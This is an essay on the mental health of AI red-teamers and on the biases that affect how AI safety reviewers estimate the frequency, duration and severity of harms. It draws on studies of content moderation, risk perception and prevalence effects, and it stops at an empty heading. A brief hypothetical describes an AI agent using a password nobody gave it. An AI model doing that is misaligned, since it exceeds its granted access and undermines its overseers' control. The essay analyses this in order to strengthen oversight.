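Most of the direct evidence on red-teamers' health comes from AURA. In summer 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. They later tested their recommendations in workshops with 14 people. They recruited participants through technology companies, contractors and referrals.

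Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red-teaming. Four of the nine and one of the seven did nothing else, while the rest did other content work too. Some interviewees had also filled in the survey, so the study included between nine and 16 red-teamers.

Red-teamers spent less time on content than the rest. They worked with it for a median of 15 hours a week and 1.5 hours at a stretch. In the whole sample, 61% spent 30–40 hours a week, and the median stretch was 3.5 hours. This difference affects any comparison between the jobs. If an hour of red-teaming did twice as much harm as an hour of moderation, someone who red-teamed for 15 hours would be about as badly off as someone who moderated for 30.

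Zhang and colleagues also found that the better some testers were at red-teaming a model, the worse they felt about themselves for making it produce harmful output. The researchers relied on what testers told them and did not measure anyone's success or guilt, so the finding does not show that good testers generally feel this way.

The survey results are milder than the interview accounts. On average, participants rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People with more weekly exposure tended to sleep worse, but the correlation was 0.36, so exposure accounted for about 13% of the variation in sleep. These figures cover the whole sample, in which moderators and labellers greatly outnumbered red-teamers.

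In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom other Koreans often look down on. The researchers measured them before and after a 45-minute session in which participants tried to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini insult people with their own educational background. The participants judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful.

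Distress and negative mood both rose sharply. The average rise in distress was 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about 17 of the 20 participants would have finished more distressed than they began. Participants also believed that others saw their group less favorably than they had thought before the session, while their personal self-esteem and positive mood did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five people. Even so, 14 of the 20 said the session had been too short.

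Some of what participants said fits AURA's finding. One was angry at having "succeeded in the attack too well", and another felt more relieved when an attack failed. But a participant who never succeeded felt ashamed, because every attempt had meant presenting himself as inferior. Kim and colleagues conclude that performance was associated with negative psychological effects, but their correlations link those effects to effort and frustration, not to the number of successful attacks.

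The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of drawing out insults from the effect of reading them. It also had no follow-up, and distress right after an upsetting task may be gone by the next morning. The participants weren't professionals, and most red-teamers do not spend their sessions inviting personal abuse. The researchers had also turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so reactions might have been worse without this screening.

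Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of professional red-teamers, though the basic design would be simple. Researchers could pair testers of similar experience, randomly assign one to draw out the harmful outputs and the other only to read the transcripts, and follow both for several months. Since both would see the same words, a consistent difference between the two groups would come from drawing out the outputs.

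The literature can look larger than it is. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-authored AURA and the papers by Gillespie's and Pendse's teams, both of which cite AURA as evidence. Gillespie and colleagues say that their essay is not based on a particular empirical study and that little empirical research exists on the subject. *Locating Risk* (2025), a study of how people who design online tasks warn workers about them, calls the risks from disturbing content underexplored.

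*Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, reports that some red-teamers felt complicit in their colleagues' suffering. A tester who draws out a disturbing image may pass it to someone else to label. In one workplace, managers gradually moved the testing of AI pornography from men to women, after a manager said that such work could affect the men's health. If the managers believed this, they were moving the risk to women instead of reducing it.

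### Anthropic's safeguards in 2022, and practice since

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually full account of how Anthropic tried to protect testers. In the study, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to make the company's models behave badly. The researchers first asked online safety professionals for advice. They then warned workers about what they might see, let them choose topics within their own tolerance for risk, and encouraged them to take breaks and limit their hours.

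A smaller group did the review task, in which they read and rated transcripts of other people's attacks. They could preview a transcript and skip it, and they shared a Slack channel with the researchers. Anthropic paid them at least $20 an hour regardless of how many transcripts they finished, because quotas can add to the stress of the material.

It also asked the reviewers how the task made them feel, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The averages were 0.31 for upset and 0.24 for ashamed, compared with 1.73 for attentive and 0.92 for inspired. One reviewer wrote that the tasks were "so fun".

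These results are encouraging, but they don't answer Pendse and colleagues, because they come from people who read transcripts. Ganguli and colleagues say that the red-teamers enjoyed their work too, based on surveys and informal feedback, but they published ratings only for the review task. Those ratings come from 49 responses by 15 people, and answering was optional, so someone who disliked the work could have left without responding.

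Most of the red-teamers also worked under different terms. The 307 Anthropic recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk earned $7.50–9.50 for each set of five conversations, so working faster earned them more. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, or more than 600 each. The most useful mood data would have come from tracking these people over time.

Anthropic considered reviewing riskier than red-teaming because reviewers had to read harmful conversations they had no part in writing. Pendse and colleagues would predict the reverse. A red-teamer chooses the topic, has some idea of what is coming and can stop, while a reviewer may come across cruel content written by a stranger without warning. Taking part may add guilt, but it may also give testers more control, and none of these studies shows which matters more.

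Letting testers choose their own topics can leave gaps in safety testing. When reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks, child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were among the less common subjects. Testers may have avoided these subjects because they were upsetting, or may not have thought of them. A company that lets all its testers avoid a subject needs another way to test it. Being able to choose topics may also help explain why the testers felt fine.

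More recent practice is harder to judge from outside. Pendse and colleagues report that OpenAI stresses mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent when it describes its work with external red-teamers. In 2024, four of Meta's red-teamers asked an audience at DEFCON to "be kind to your red teams". Neither account shows how many hours testers work, whether contractors get the same help as employees, or whether anyone measures testers' health over time. Companies have said little publicly about this in 2025 and 2026. Automated red-teaming may reduce the need for people to write attacks, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that it could also divert resources from protecting the red-teamers who remain.

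Offering testers professional support also doesn't show that they are protected. Everyone in the AURA survey had access to it, but only five of the nine red-teamers used it, compared with 43 of the other 58 people. With so few red-teamers, the difference could be due to chance. Gillespie and colleagues criticise organisers who declare an event safe because nobody visited the on-call therapists. People may stay away because they are well, but they may also fear for their jobs or believe that a confidentiality agreement prevents them from talking.

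### What closeness does to judgement

Immersion can also make testers fond of a system. In 2024, some outside red-teamers told ChatGPT's new voice "I'll miss you," even though their job was to find its faults. Some of them may have been joking or polite. But a tester who enjoys a system's company may excuse an answer she would have reported on the first day, or stop trying to provoke it because doing so has begun to feel rude.

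A tester who grows fond of a chatbot also learns something about what it may do to a lonely user, which she could not have learned from a table of error rates. She may still misjudge the cause. The testers' goodbyes drew attention to the voice, but according to Khaleej Times, the researchers who later studied ChatGPT's users were surprised to find that voice mode made no difference.

No study in this literature measures whether attached testers find fewer faults. Anthropic's review task offers a hint that people who draw out an output judge it differently from people who only read it. Three reviewers rated whether each sampled attack had succeeded, and the researchers compared their ratings with the original tester's. On a yes-or-no scale, agreement measured by Fleiss's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) was 0.49 with the tester included and 0.55 among the reviewers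 alone.

The difference is small and has an innocent explanation, since the tester knew what she was trying to achieve and the reviewers did not. It is still a reason to have someone who has never talked to the system rate a sample of the same conversations. For a voice product, that person would need to hear the recordings, because a transcript leaves out the sighs and pauses that made the voice seem human.

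Testers who draw out harmful outputs themselves can also give the system's words too much authority. Kim's participants knew they were testing for bias and had asked for the insults themselves, but some still came to accept what the chatbot told them about their group. One explained that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the chatbot had learned from what society writes. A tester who accepts such claims may record a prejudiced answer as an uncomfortable fact. Several participants struggled with this and classified answers as safe, despite their discomfort, because the answers cited statistics.

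### Material that testers may not generate

In many countries it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, including computer-generated ones. A tester who asks an image generator for such an image and receives it has made one, and the law generally has no exception for product testing. Companies therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the training data contained known abuse images, and they may not learn that a safeguard fails until an offender has got past it.

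In November 2025 the British government proposed a way around this, which would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce such material. The proposal was an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Testing may not have begun, because parts of a British Act often take effect only when ministers make further regulations, and under the proposal ministers would also have to decide who may test and under what conditions. The status of the scheme in late 2026 is unclear, so a company would be unwise to treat the Act as permission unless it holds an authorisation.

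Authorised testing would let overseers check directly for a harm they can now only infer. It would also expose testers to images that the ban keeps from them. Some moderators already find such images coming back to them outside work, and an authorised tester would also know that she had asked for the image herself.

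## How seeing individual cases changes estimates of risk

Reading harmful outputs can affect an overseer's judgement as well as her health. Suppose she reads a transcript in which a chatbot tells a user to stop taking his medication, and she decides the system is more dangerous than she had thought. She may have changed her mind about how often this happens, how bad it is when it does, or how soon the company has to act. The transcript is good evidence of how bad a case can be, but it shows only that the rate is above zero, not whether the problem is growing. If she raises all three estimates because the transcript alarmed her, she is using evidence of severity to judge frequency and urgency.

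### Estimating frequency from memory

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are easier to recall, but vivid and heavily publicised things are also easier to recall.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues showed 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, pairs drawn from 41 causes of death in the United States and asked which killed more people. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though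 asthma killed about 20 times as many.

In another experiment, the researchers told students that about 50,000 Americans died in motor vehicle accidents each year and asked them to estimate the deaths from the other 40 causes.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 |
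| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

The students overestimated deaths from most of the rare causes and underestimated deaths from the common ones, whether or not the causes were dramatic. Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that the students overestimated dramatic causes of death relative to quiet ones. For example, homicide killed fewer people than suicide, but the students ranked it higher. The local newspaper had reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides.

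The researchers warned a new group that publicity and memorable details could distort their answers, and asked them not to be swayed. This group did no better than people who had received no warning.

Later evidence for the second pattern is weak. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the original data along with two later studies of the same causes, from Germany and Switzerland. The media gave dramatic causes too much coverage in all three countries, but people overestimated those causes only in the American data. With the three studies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes by about seven to one.

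People's estimates did follow the number of deaths they could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances. Pachur infers that people discount examples they know from the media. The analysis compared rankings of causes, not the estimates themselves, so it could have missed smaller distortions. Media coverage may also affect how worried people are, even if it doesn't affect how common they think a danger is.

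If overseers behave the same way, a board member who reads a news story about a chatbot user who was suicidal may not raise her estimate of how common such cases are. She would be more likely to raise it if the user were her neighbour's son. A reviewer is somewhere between these two situations, because she doesn't know the users but reads their words every day. If she treats them as people she has met, she will base her estimate on a sample of conversations that a classifier selected because they looked harmful.

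### Why lasting cases fill the queue

A reviewer can remember every case accurately and still misjudge the overall risk, because some cases are more likely to reach her than others. The same problem in medicine partly explains why clinicians and researchers have disagreed about the long-term outlook for schizophrenia, alcoholism and opiate addiction. A clinician sees people who are ill now, and someone who is ill for ten years is far more likely to be among them than someone who is ill for a month. Researchers more often study a group closer to everyone who ever falls ill, including those who recover quickly. The clinician's view of the disease is therefore too pessimistic, an error known as the clinician's illusion. *The clinician's illusion and the psychotherapy practice* (1994) describes a similar imbalance among therapists, who spend most of their time on long-term patients although most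 patients come for relatively few sessions.

Suppose 100 users of a chatbot get into trouble, 90 of them for one week and 10 for 50 weeks. The brief cases add up to 90 user-weeks and the lasting ones to 500. A reviewer who samples these user-weeks at random will see a lasting case 500/590, or 85%, of the time, although only 10% of the users had one.

She will also overestimate how long trouble lasts. The average per person is (90 × 1 + 10 × 50)/100 = 5.9 weeks, but the average for the cases she sees is (90 × 1 + 500 × 50)/590 = 42.5 weeks. In general, the average duration in a sample like hers is μ + σ²/μ, where μ is the average duration per person and σ² is the variance. The more people differ in how long their trouble lasts, the more she will overestimate it. Sampling by message can make this worse. If the users with lasting trouble also send ten times as many messages each week, they will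 account for 98% of the messages from users in trouble.

The reviewer could correct for this by weighting each case by one divided by its length. If 85 of her 100 cases lasted fifty weeks and 15 lasted one week, the weights add up to 1.7 for the long cases and 15 for the short ones, so she would correctly estimate that about 10% of the people had lasting trouble. But many of the cases are still going on, so she can't know how long they will last. It is simpler to list everyone who got into trouble during a period and draw people from that list at random.

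She is making a mistake if she uses her queue to predict what will happen to a user whose trouble began this morning, since nine in ten recover within a week. She can still use it to see where most of the suffering is, because ten people account for 85% of the weeks of trouble.

For the same 100 people, a weekly rate can mislead a decision-maker in the opposite direction. If their trouble is spread evenly over a year, only about 11 of them will be in trouble in any given week. A decision-maker who mistook the weekly figure for the total number of people affected would miss almost 90% of them, most of whom were in trouble only briefly.

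### Why reading ordinary outputs can make people too calm

Someone who reads random outputs instead of flagged ones may underestimate a rare harm. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig et al., 2004) gives the example of a childhood vaccine. Parents who look up its side effects learn that up to one child in 1,000 gets a high fever and about one in 14,000 has seizures. Doctors know the same statistics, but they have also vaccinated many children without seeing either side effect. Doctors and parents may disagree about the vaccine partly because they learned about its risks in different ways.

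The researchers tested this with 100 students and six choices between gambles. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among the 25 students who read these odds, 36% took the gamble. Another 25 learned the odds by pressing buttons that showed sample outcomes, as many times as they liked, before making the real choice. In this group, 72% took the gamble.

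Over the six choices, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who sampled generally chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their odds warranted, while those who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes mattered more. The researchers inferred this from the choices and did not ask the students to estimate probabilities, so a student could have known the odds well and still given the rare loss too little weight.

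Small samples explain much of the difference. The students typically sampled only 15 outcomes per choice, and 78% of the time they saw the rare outcome less often than its odds implied. A small sample usually contains too few rare events and occasionally far too many.

The same thing can happen to a team of reviewers. Suppose ten of them each read 1,000 random transcripts, and a harm occurs in one transcript in 10,000. Typically, nine will find no cases and get the impression that the harm doesn't happen. The tenth will find one case and, going by her own sample, think the harm is ten times as common as it is. Their combined count of one case in 10,000 transcripts matches the true rate. If they share impressions first, the nine may talk the tenth out of her concern, so they should add up their counts before anyone gives an opinion.

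The difference between learning from experience and from a description is smaller in the wider literature. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) analysed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was certain and 7.5 when both were risky. Small samples were the largest cause. In 36% of the trials where people chose how much to sample, they never saw at least one possible outcome. But some of the gap remained even when people had seen each outcome about as often as its odds implied.

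Deciding whether to release an AI system is more like the first kind of choice, because the losses from a delay are fairly predictable, while a release carries a small chance of serious harm. For choices of that kind, Wulff and colleagues also found that the gap grew as the rare outcome became rarer. However, the rarest outcome in the 2004 experiment had a 2.5% chance, about 36 times OpenAI's 0.07% estimate for psychosis and mania. The students were also playing for two cents a point.

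A reviewer of the flagged queue doesn't have this problem, because harm isn't rare in what she reads (about 6% of conversations in the earlier classifier example). Wulff and colleagues found that people who learn by sampling often choose the option with the best average result in their sample. If reviewers reason similarly, she may draw sensible conclusions from the queue and still be far too alarmed about the system, because harm is much more common in the queue than in ordinary traffic.

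When a person stops reading can also affect her estimate of risk. Wulff and colleagues found that people gave extra weight to the latest outcomes only if they could choose when to stop, apparently because certain outcomes prompted them to stop. Similarly, an overseer might read random transcripts until she finds a harmful one, then estimate the harm rate as one divided by the number she read. If the true rate is p, her estimate will average p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p), which is 4.7% for a true rate of 1%. The average is too high because she sometimes finds a harmful transcript almost immediately, which makes her estimate very high. She can avoid this bias by deciding beforehand how many transcripts to read.

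### How bad it is for one person

A rate contains little information about severity, so individual cases add the most there. But readers may also respond to the victim being a particular person, regardless of what happened to him. This response is hard to separate from the response to severity, because identifying a victim usually means providing information about him. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) tried to isolate the effect of identification by determining who the victim was without telling participants anything personal about the victim, and found that this alone made people care more.

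In the later field experiments reported in *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic taught people that donors tend to give more to an identified victim than to victims described by statistics. People who had learned this gave less to the identified victim but no more to the statistical ones, so total giving fell. The British Psychological Society quotes the researchers' conclusion that this insight "seems to breed callousness".

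These results have not replicated well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replication attempts, reports that Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 research in 2024 and found no support for the identified victim effect. Identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in people's responses (95% confidence interval up to 0.3%). If people don't respond differently to identified and statistical victims, the finding about teaching them to notice the difference is also in doubt.

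Another replication tested Kogut and Ritov's influential 2005 finding that the effect is limited to single victims. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated one of the 2005 experiments with 2,003 Americans online in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, they found no evidence that people were willing to contribute more to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one. Real donations might differ from stated willingness, but safety staff shouldn't count on a name and a photograph to make executives take a harm seriously.

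Overseers can rely more on the facts in a transcript. A dashboard may count Allan Brooks as one user with signs of delusion, but his transcript also shows that he spent 300 hours talking with the chatbot and that it falsely promised to escalate the conversation. An overseer who rates the harm as more severe after learning this has corrected an estimate that was too low.

She can check whether she is responding to the facts or to the person by asking a colleague to rate an anonymous summary with the same facts. If the colleague's rating is just as high, the facts probably explain hers. If it is much lower, she may be reacting to the man, or the summary may have left out something important about tone. Her final rating should apply equally to users whose names she doesn't know.

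A severe case may also be unusual for its category. Suppose 1,000 users have the same kind of problem, and the harm, on a scale from 0 to 7, is rated 7 for 50 of them and 2 for the other 950. The ratings add up to 2,250. An overseer who has read only one of the 50 worst transcripts, and assumes the rest are like it, will estimate a total of 7,000, about three times the actual figure. She can avoid this error by reading several randomly chosen cases from the category before she rates it.

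When a prosecutor wants to show jurors photographs of a murder victim's wounds, the court has to weigh what the photographs would prove against how much they might shock the jurors. In American federal courts, a judge can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Photographs can help show how the victim died or how brutal the attack was. But if the only dispute is over who did it, they may prove very little, and a horrified juror might convict on weaker evidence than she would otherwise accept.

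An overseer who sees a gruesome image from an image generator can ask which disputed point it helps to settle. The image is direct evidence of how bad the system's outputs can be. It is almost no help in deciding which of two versions produces such images more often, but someone who has just seen it may be inclined to blame whichever version made it.

### How soon the company has to act

Urgency depends on how much harm each week of delay adds. A severe problem that affects the same few people each month may be less urgent than a milder one that doubles every week. The experiments on gambles, causes of death and donations did not measure how soon people wanted something done, so the discussion of urgency that follows relies on arithmetic rather than psychological evidence.

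A transcript of a user in trouble can make a case feel urgent, and for that user it may well be. But whether the company should withdraw the model immediately depends on how many new cases are coming, which one transcript can't show. Several similar cases arriving together can be an early sign that cases are increasing, as the emails to Sam Altman in March 2025 were, but a reviewer may also mistake a steady stream of cases for an increase.

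Suppose a new model gets ten more users into trouble every week. Nine of them stay in trouble for one week, and one stays in trouble for fifty weeks. In week 51 the company introduces a fix that prevents new cases but doesn't help users already in trouble.

| Week | Brief cases | Lasting cases | Total in trouble | Share lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 19 | 53% |
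| 50 | 9 | 50 | 59 | 85% |
| 51 (after the fix) | 0 | 49 | 49 | 100% |
| 75 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 100% |

In the first week, the reviewer can't tell which of the ten users will still be in trouble a year later, so the problem looks brief and mild. Over the next 49 weeks, the number of ongoing cases grows almost sixfold, and she might conclude that the model is getting worse, although the number of new cases each week hasn't changed. After the fix, she sees only long, serious cases, so she may think the fix failed even though it has stopped all new cases.

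A decision-maker who sees only the total would make some of the same mistakes. Both would do better with a count of cases by the week the trouble began, which would stay at ten for fifty weeks and then drop to zero. To produce this count, someone usually has to read at least part of each conversation to work out when the trouble started.

### Showing the rate beside the case

The people in these experiments were mostly students, League members and online volunteers, so applying the results to overseers takes some guesswork. The results suggest that safety staff who work on a flagged queue will overestimate how common a harm is and how long it lasts. They should judge severity well, at least until months of exposure dull their reactions. Staff who read random ordinary outputs will mostly worry too little about rare harms, though the few who happen to find a case may worry too much.

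Red-teamers see how a system behaves under attack, which may differ greatly from how it behaves with ordinary users. They know this, but knowing it may not completely protect their judgment, since some of the South Korean students came to accept insults that they themselves had requested. Those insults were about a social group, not AI risk, so the comparison is loose.

Decision-makers who rely on a dashboard may know the rate of harmful outputs fairly well but have little idea how bad a typical one is. If the experiments on gambles carry over, they will also give a small stated chance of disaster more weight than staff who have read thousands of harmless outputs do. Executives and safety staff could then disagree about how much a rate of 0.07% matters, even if both accept the figure, much as parents and doctors might disagree about a vaccine. A decision-maker who sees one terrible transcript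 learns something about severity, but she may also raise her estimate of how common such cases are.

Warnings alone did not help the people who judged causes of death, so changing what overseers see looks more promising than telling them to be careful. Each case could come with a short note on how it reached the overseer, how many users have similar trouble, and how long that trouble usually lasts for each user. A note on a flagged conversation might read: "Software flagged this conversation. About 6% of flagged conversations are harmful, compared with 0.07% of all conversations." If Pachur is right that people discount examples from sources they distrust, stating clearly where a case came from may help by itself.

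Some evidence supports combining the two kinds of information. Wulff and colleagues cite several studies in which people made better choices when they had both a description of the odds and experience of the outcomes. A printed number may still have too little influence, though. Hertwig and colleagues cite research in which doctors used base rates properly when they had learned them from their own patients, but not when they were given them as figures. Wulff and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people with little knowledge of statistics drew accurate conclusions after watching simulated outcomes one at a time. A company could try something similar by showing the harmful conversation as one red square among about 1,400 grey ones, or by letting the reader open a random selection of the grey ones.

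Breaking a hard estimate into easier ones can also help. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest estimating road deaths by starting with the population, the number of trips per person and the chance of dying on a trip. An overseer could start with how many people use the chatbot each week, then estimate what share of them have very long conversations and what share of those conversations go wrong. She can get the first two numbers from the company's records, so she only has to guess the third.

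Putting a number beside a case could weaken the reader's response to the case. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports that in numerous studies many people responded with more compassion to one identified victim than to a victim presented together with statistics. The failed replications make this less worrying, but a company can easily guard against it by having the reader score the severity of the case before she sees the number.

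A company could easily test whether any of this works for overseers. It could give half its reviewers the case with the note and the other half the case alone, then ask both groups what share of users are affected, how bad the harm is and how many new cases appear each week. It could compare their answers with measurements from random samples. It should run the same test with executives, who read far fewer cases and may respond differently.

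The note can do harm if its rate is wrong or missing. A classifier that can't recognise a new kind of harm will produce a rate near zero, and a reader may then dismiss a real problem as a one-off. An accurate note on the emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March 2025 would have given the rate as "not measured".

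## How long exposure shifts a reviewer's standards

A note about base rates can correct a reviewer's estimate of how common a harm is, but only if her standard for what counts as harmful stays the same. After six months on a queue, she may pass replies she would have flagged in her first week, or flag replies she would have passed, which would change the harm rate she reports even if the system stayed the same.

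There is evidence that standards drift in both directions. But most of the experiments lasted no more than a few hours, and no published study seems to follow AI reviewers' standards over months.

### Getting used to harm

In *Desensitization and Resensitization to Violence Against Women* (1995), Mullin and Linz showed people a series of sexually violent films over several days. As the series went on, the viewers reacted less strongly and rated the films as less violent. Three days after the last film, they had less sympathy for victims of domestic violence and thought the victims' injuries were less severe than did people who had seen none of the films. At five days, this difference had disappeared.

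For an overseer, the lower ratings matter more than the weaker feelings. A reviewer who works from a written guide can score a reply correctly even if she feels nothing, but one who judges severity by how upset she feels will give lower scores as she gets used to the material. The quick recovery is reassuring, although it followed a few films, not a year of daily work. Repetition may also affect moral judgement. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which wrongdoing seemed less unethical to people who had read about it repeatedly.

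Whole organisations can also get used to a danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the best-known case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed hot gas would never damage them. In 1981 engineers found that gas had eroded a ring on the shuttle's second flight. They investigated, calculated that a ring could lose more material and still seal the joint, and accepted the risk. More flights returned safely with damaged rings, and each one seemed to confirm the calculation. On a cold morning in January 1986 a joint failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

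Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People accept one departure from what they expected, then use it as the baseline for judging the next. In her account, the engineers followed the rules and recorded their reasoning at each step rather than acting recklessly. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, objected that the rings were not designed to erode, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong and could not show that the joint was safe.

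The same could happen with an AI agent that uses a password nobody gave it. Investigators find no damage and list the incident as known behaviour. The next model does it slightly more often, and the safety report compares its rate with the previous model's instead of with the original expectation that no model would do it at all.

Vaughan's case is weaker evidence that closeness itself makes people lenient. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that built the boosters, had examined the damaged joints himself, and six months before the accident he warned in writing that a failure could cost lives. He and other engineers argued against the launch the night before, but managers overruled them. Decision-makers can also get used to a danger from a distance. A board that has seen a rate of 0.07% every quarter for two years may stop asking whether it is acceptable.

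### Missing what rarely appears

A reviewer can also become too lenient without changing her mind, because people often overlook things that rarely appear. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Some of these misses may be hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), ran a similar experiment in which half of the 20 participants could press a key to correct their previous answer. When 2% of images contained a target, participants who could correct their answers missed 10% of the targets, while those who could not missed 31%. Participants had seen many of the targets they missed but had answered "no" too quickly, out of habit. Fleck and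 Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity explained missed tumours, since radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

A later study suggests that radiologists do miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the scans in that period showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the 50 planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. They knew that the second round was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work, so those seven were visible.

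Many harms in AI outputs are rarer than 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players looking for illegal items spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Misses like these weaken the rule of three, which assumes the reader catches every case. If she finds no harm in 1,000 transcripts, the upper bound on the rate of harm rises from 0.3% to 0.43% if she would miss 30% of cases, and to 1.1% if she would spot only 27%.

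### Finding more when there is less to find

People can also become stricter when what they are looking for becomes rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who saw a steady mix of colours did not change how they judged the dots.

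The shift still appeared when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked students to answer consistently. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent students reduced the shift by about 30% on the paper's main statistical measure. When blue dots instead became more common, students called fewer dots blue.

Two further experiments used material closer to what a reviewer sees. In one, 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, the students began to see neutral ones as threats. In the other, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them it would relieve itching, and record their reactions when it caused itching instead. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about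 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Levari and colleagues suggest that people who succeed in reducing a problem may fail to notice, because they judge each new case against a background they have improved. This could easily happen to reviewers of an AI system. Suppose they label 10,000 random transcripts a month, of which 100 are clearly harmful and 300 are borderline. An update removes 80 of the clearly harmful ones and leaves the number of borderline ones unchanged. Reviewers mark 10% of the borderline transcripts as harmful before the update and 35% after it.

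| | Before the update | After, same standard | After, wider standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Borderline but marked harmful | 30 | 30 | 105 |
| Reported harm rate | 1.30% | 0.50% | 1.25% |

The update removed 80% of the clear harm, but the dashboard shows only a 4% drop. A decision-maker might conclude that the update failed and cancel the work that produced it.

Once a chatbot has stopped giving instructions for suicide, its owners may be right to widen their standard for bad replies to include ones that are merely cold. But it is a mistake to compare rates of bad replies from before and after the change as if they measured the same thing.

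### Which way a reviewer is likely to drift

When targets are rare, people miss them in some experiments and see too many in others. The difference seems to depend partly on whether they get feedback. For *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues repeated the dot experiment with and without feedback after each answer, and analysed results from 51 people. As blue dots became rarer, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more dots blue if they didn't.

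The researchers' explanation is that people try to correct themselves with whatever information they have. Someone without feedback notices that she hardly ever says "blue" any more, suspects she is missing blue dots, and says it more often. Someone with feedback sees that a growing share of her mistakes are false alarms, because most dots are now purple, and becomes more cautious about calling a dot blue.

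In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, the psychologist Patrick Cox (2026) found a similar pattern when people searched for a letter T among Ls. With feedback, 106 people missed more targets when targets were rare. Without feedback, another 98 people missed no more targets than before but raised more false alarms.

Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because people in Fleck and Mitroff's study received none and still missed many rare targets. The widening also seems less reliable in realistic tasks. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe studies of road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which people without feedback did not reliably become stricter. Lyu and colleagues report that fingerprint examiners without feedback did not shift in either direction.

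If these results carry over, which way a reviewer's standards drift will depend on the job. A contractor who rates chatbot replies all day and never hears whether her ratings were right is like the people who got no feedback, so she may become stricter as the replies improve. Someone looking for one bad line in an agent's log is doing a search task, so they are more likely to miss it.

A reviewer who escalates cases may learn about her false alarms more often than her misses. She finds out when a specialist dismisses a case she escalated, but she usually hears nothing more about a harmful conversation she passed. This should make her more lenient.

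### Suspicion and belief

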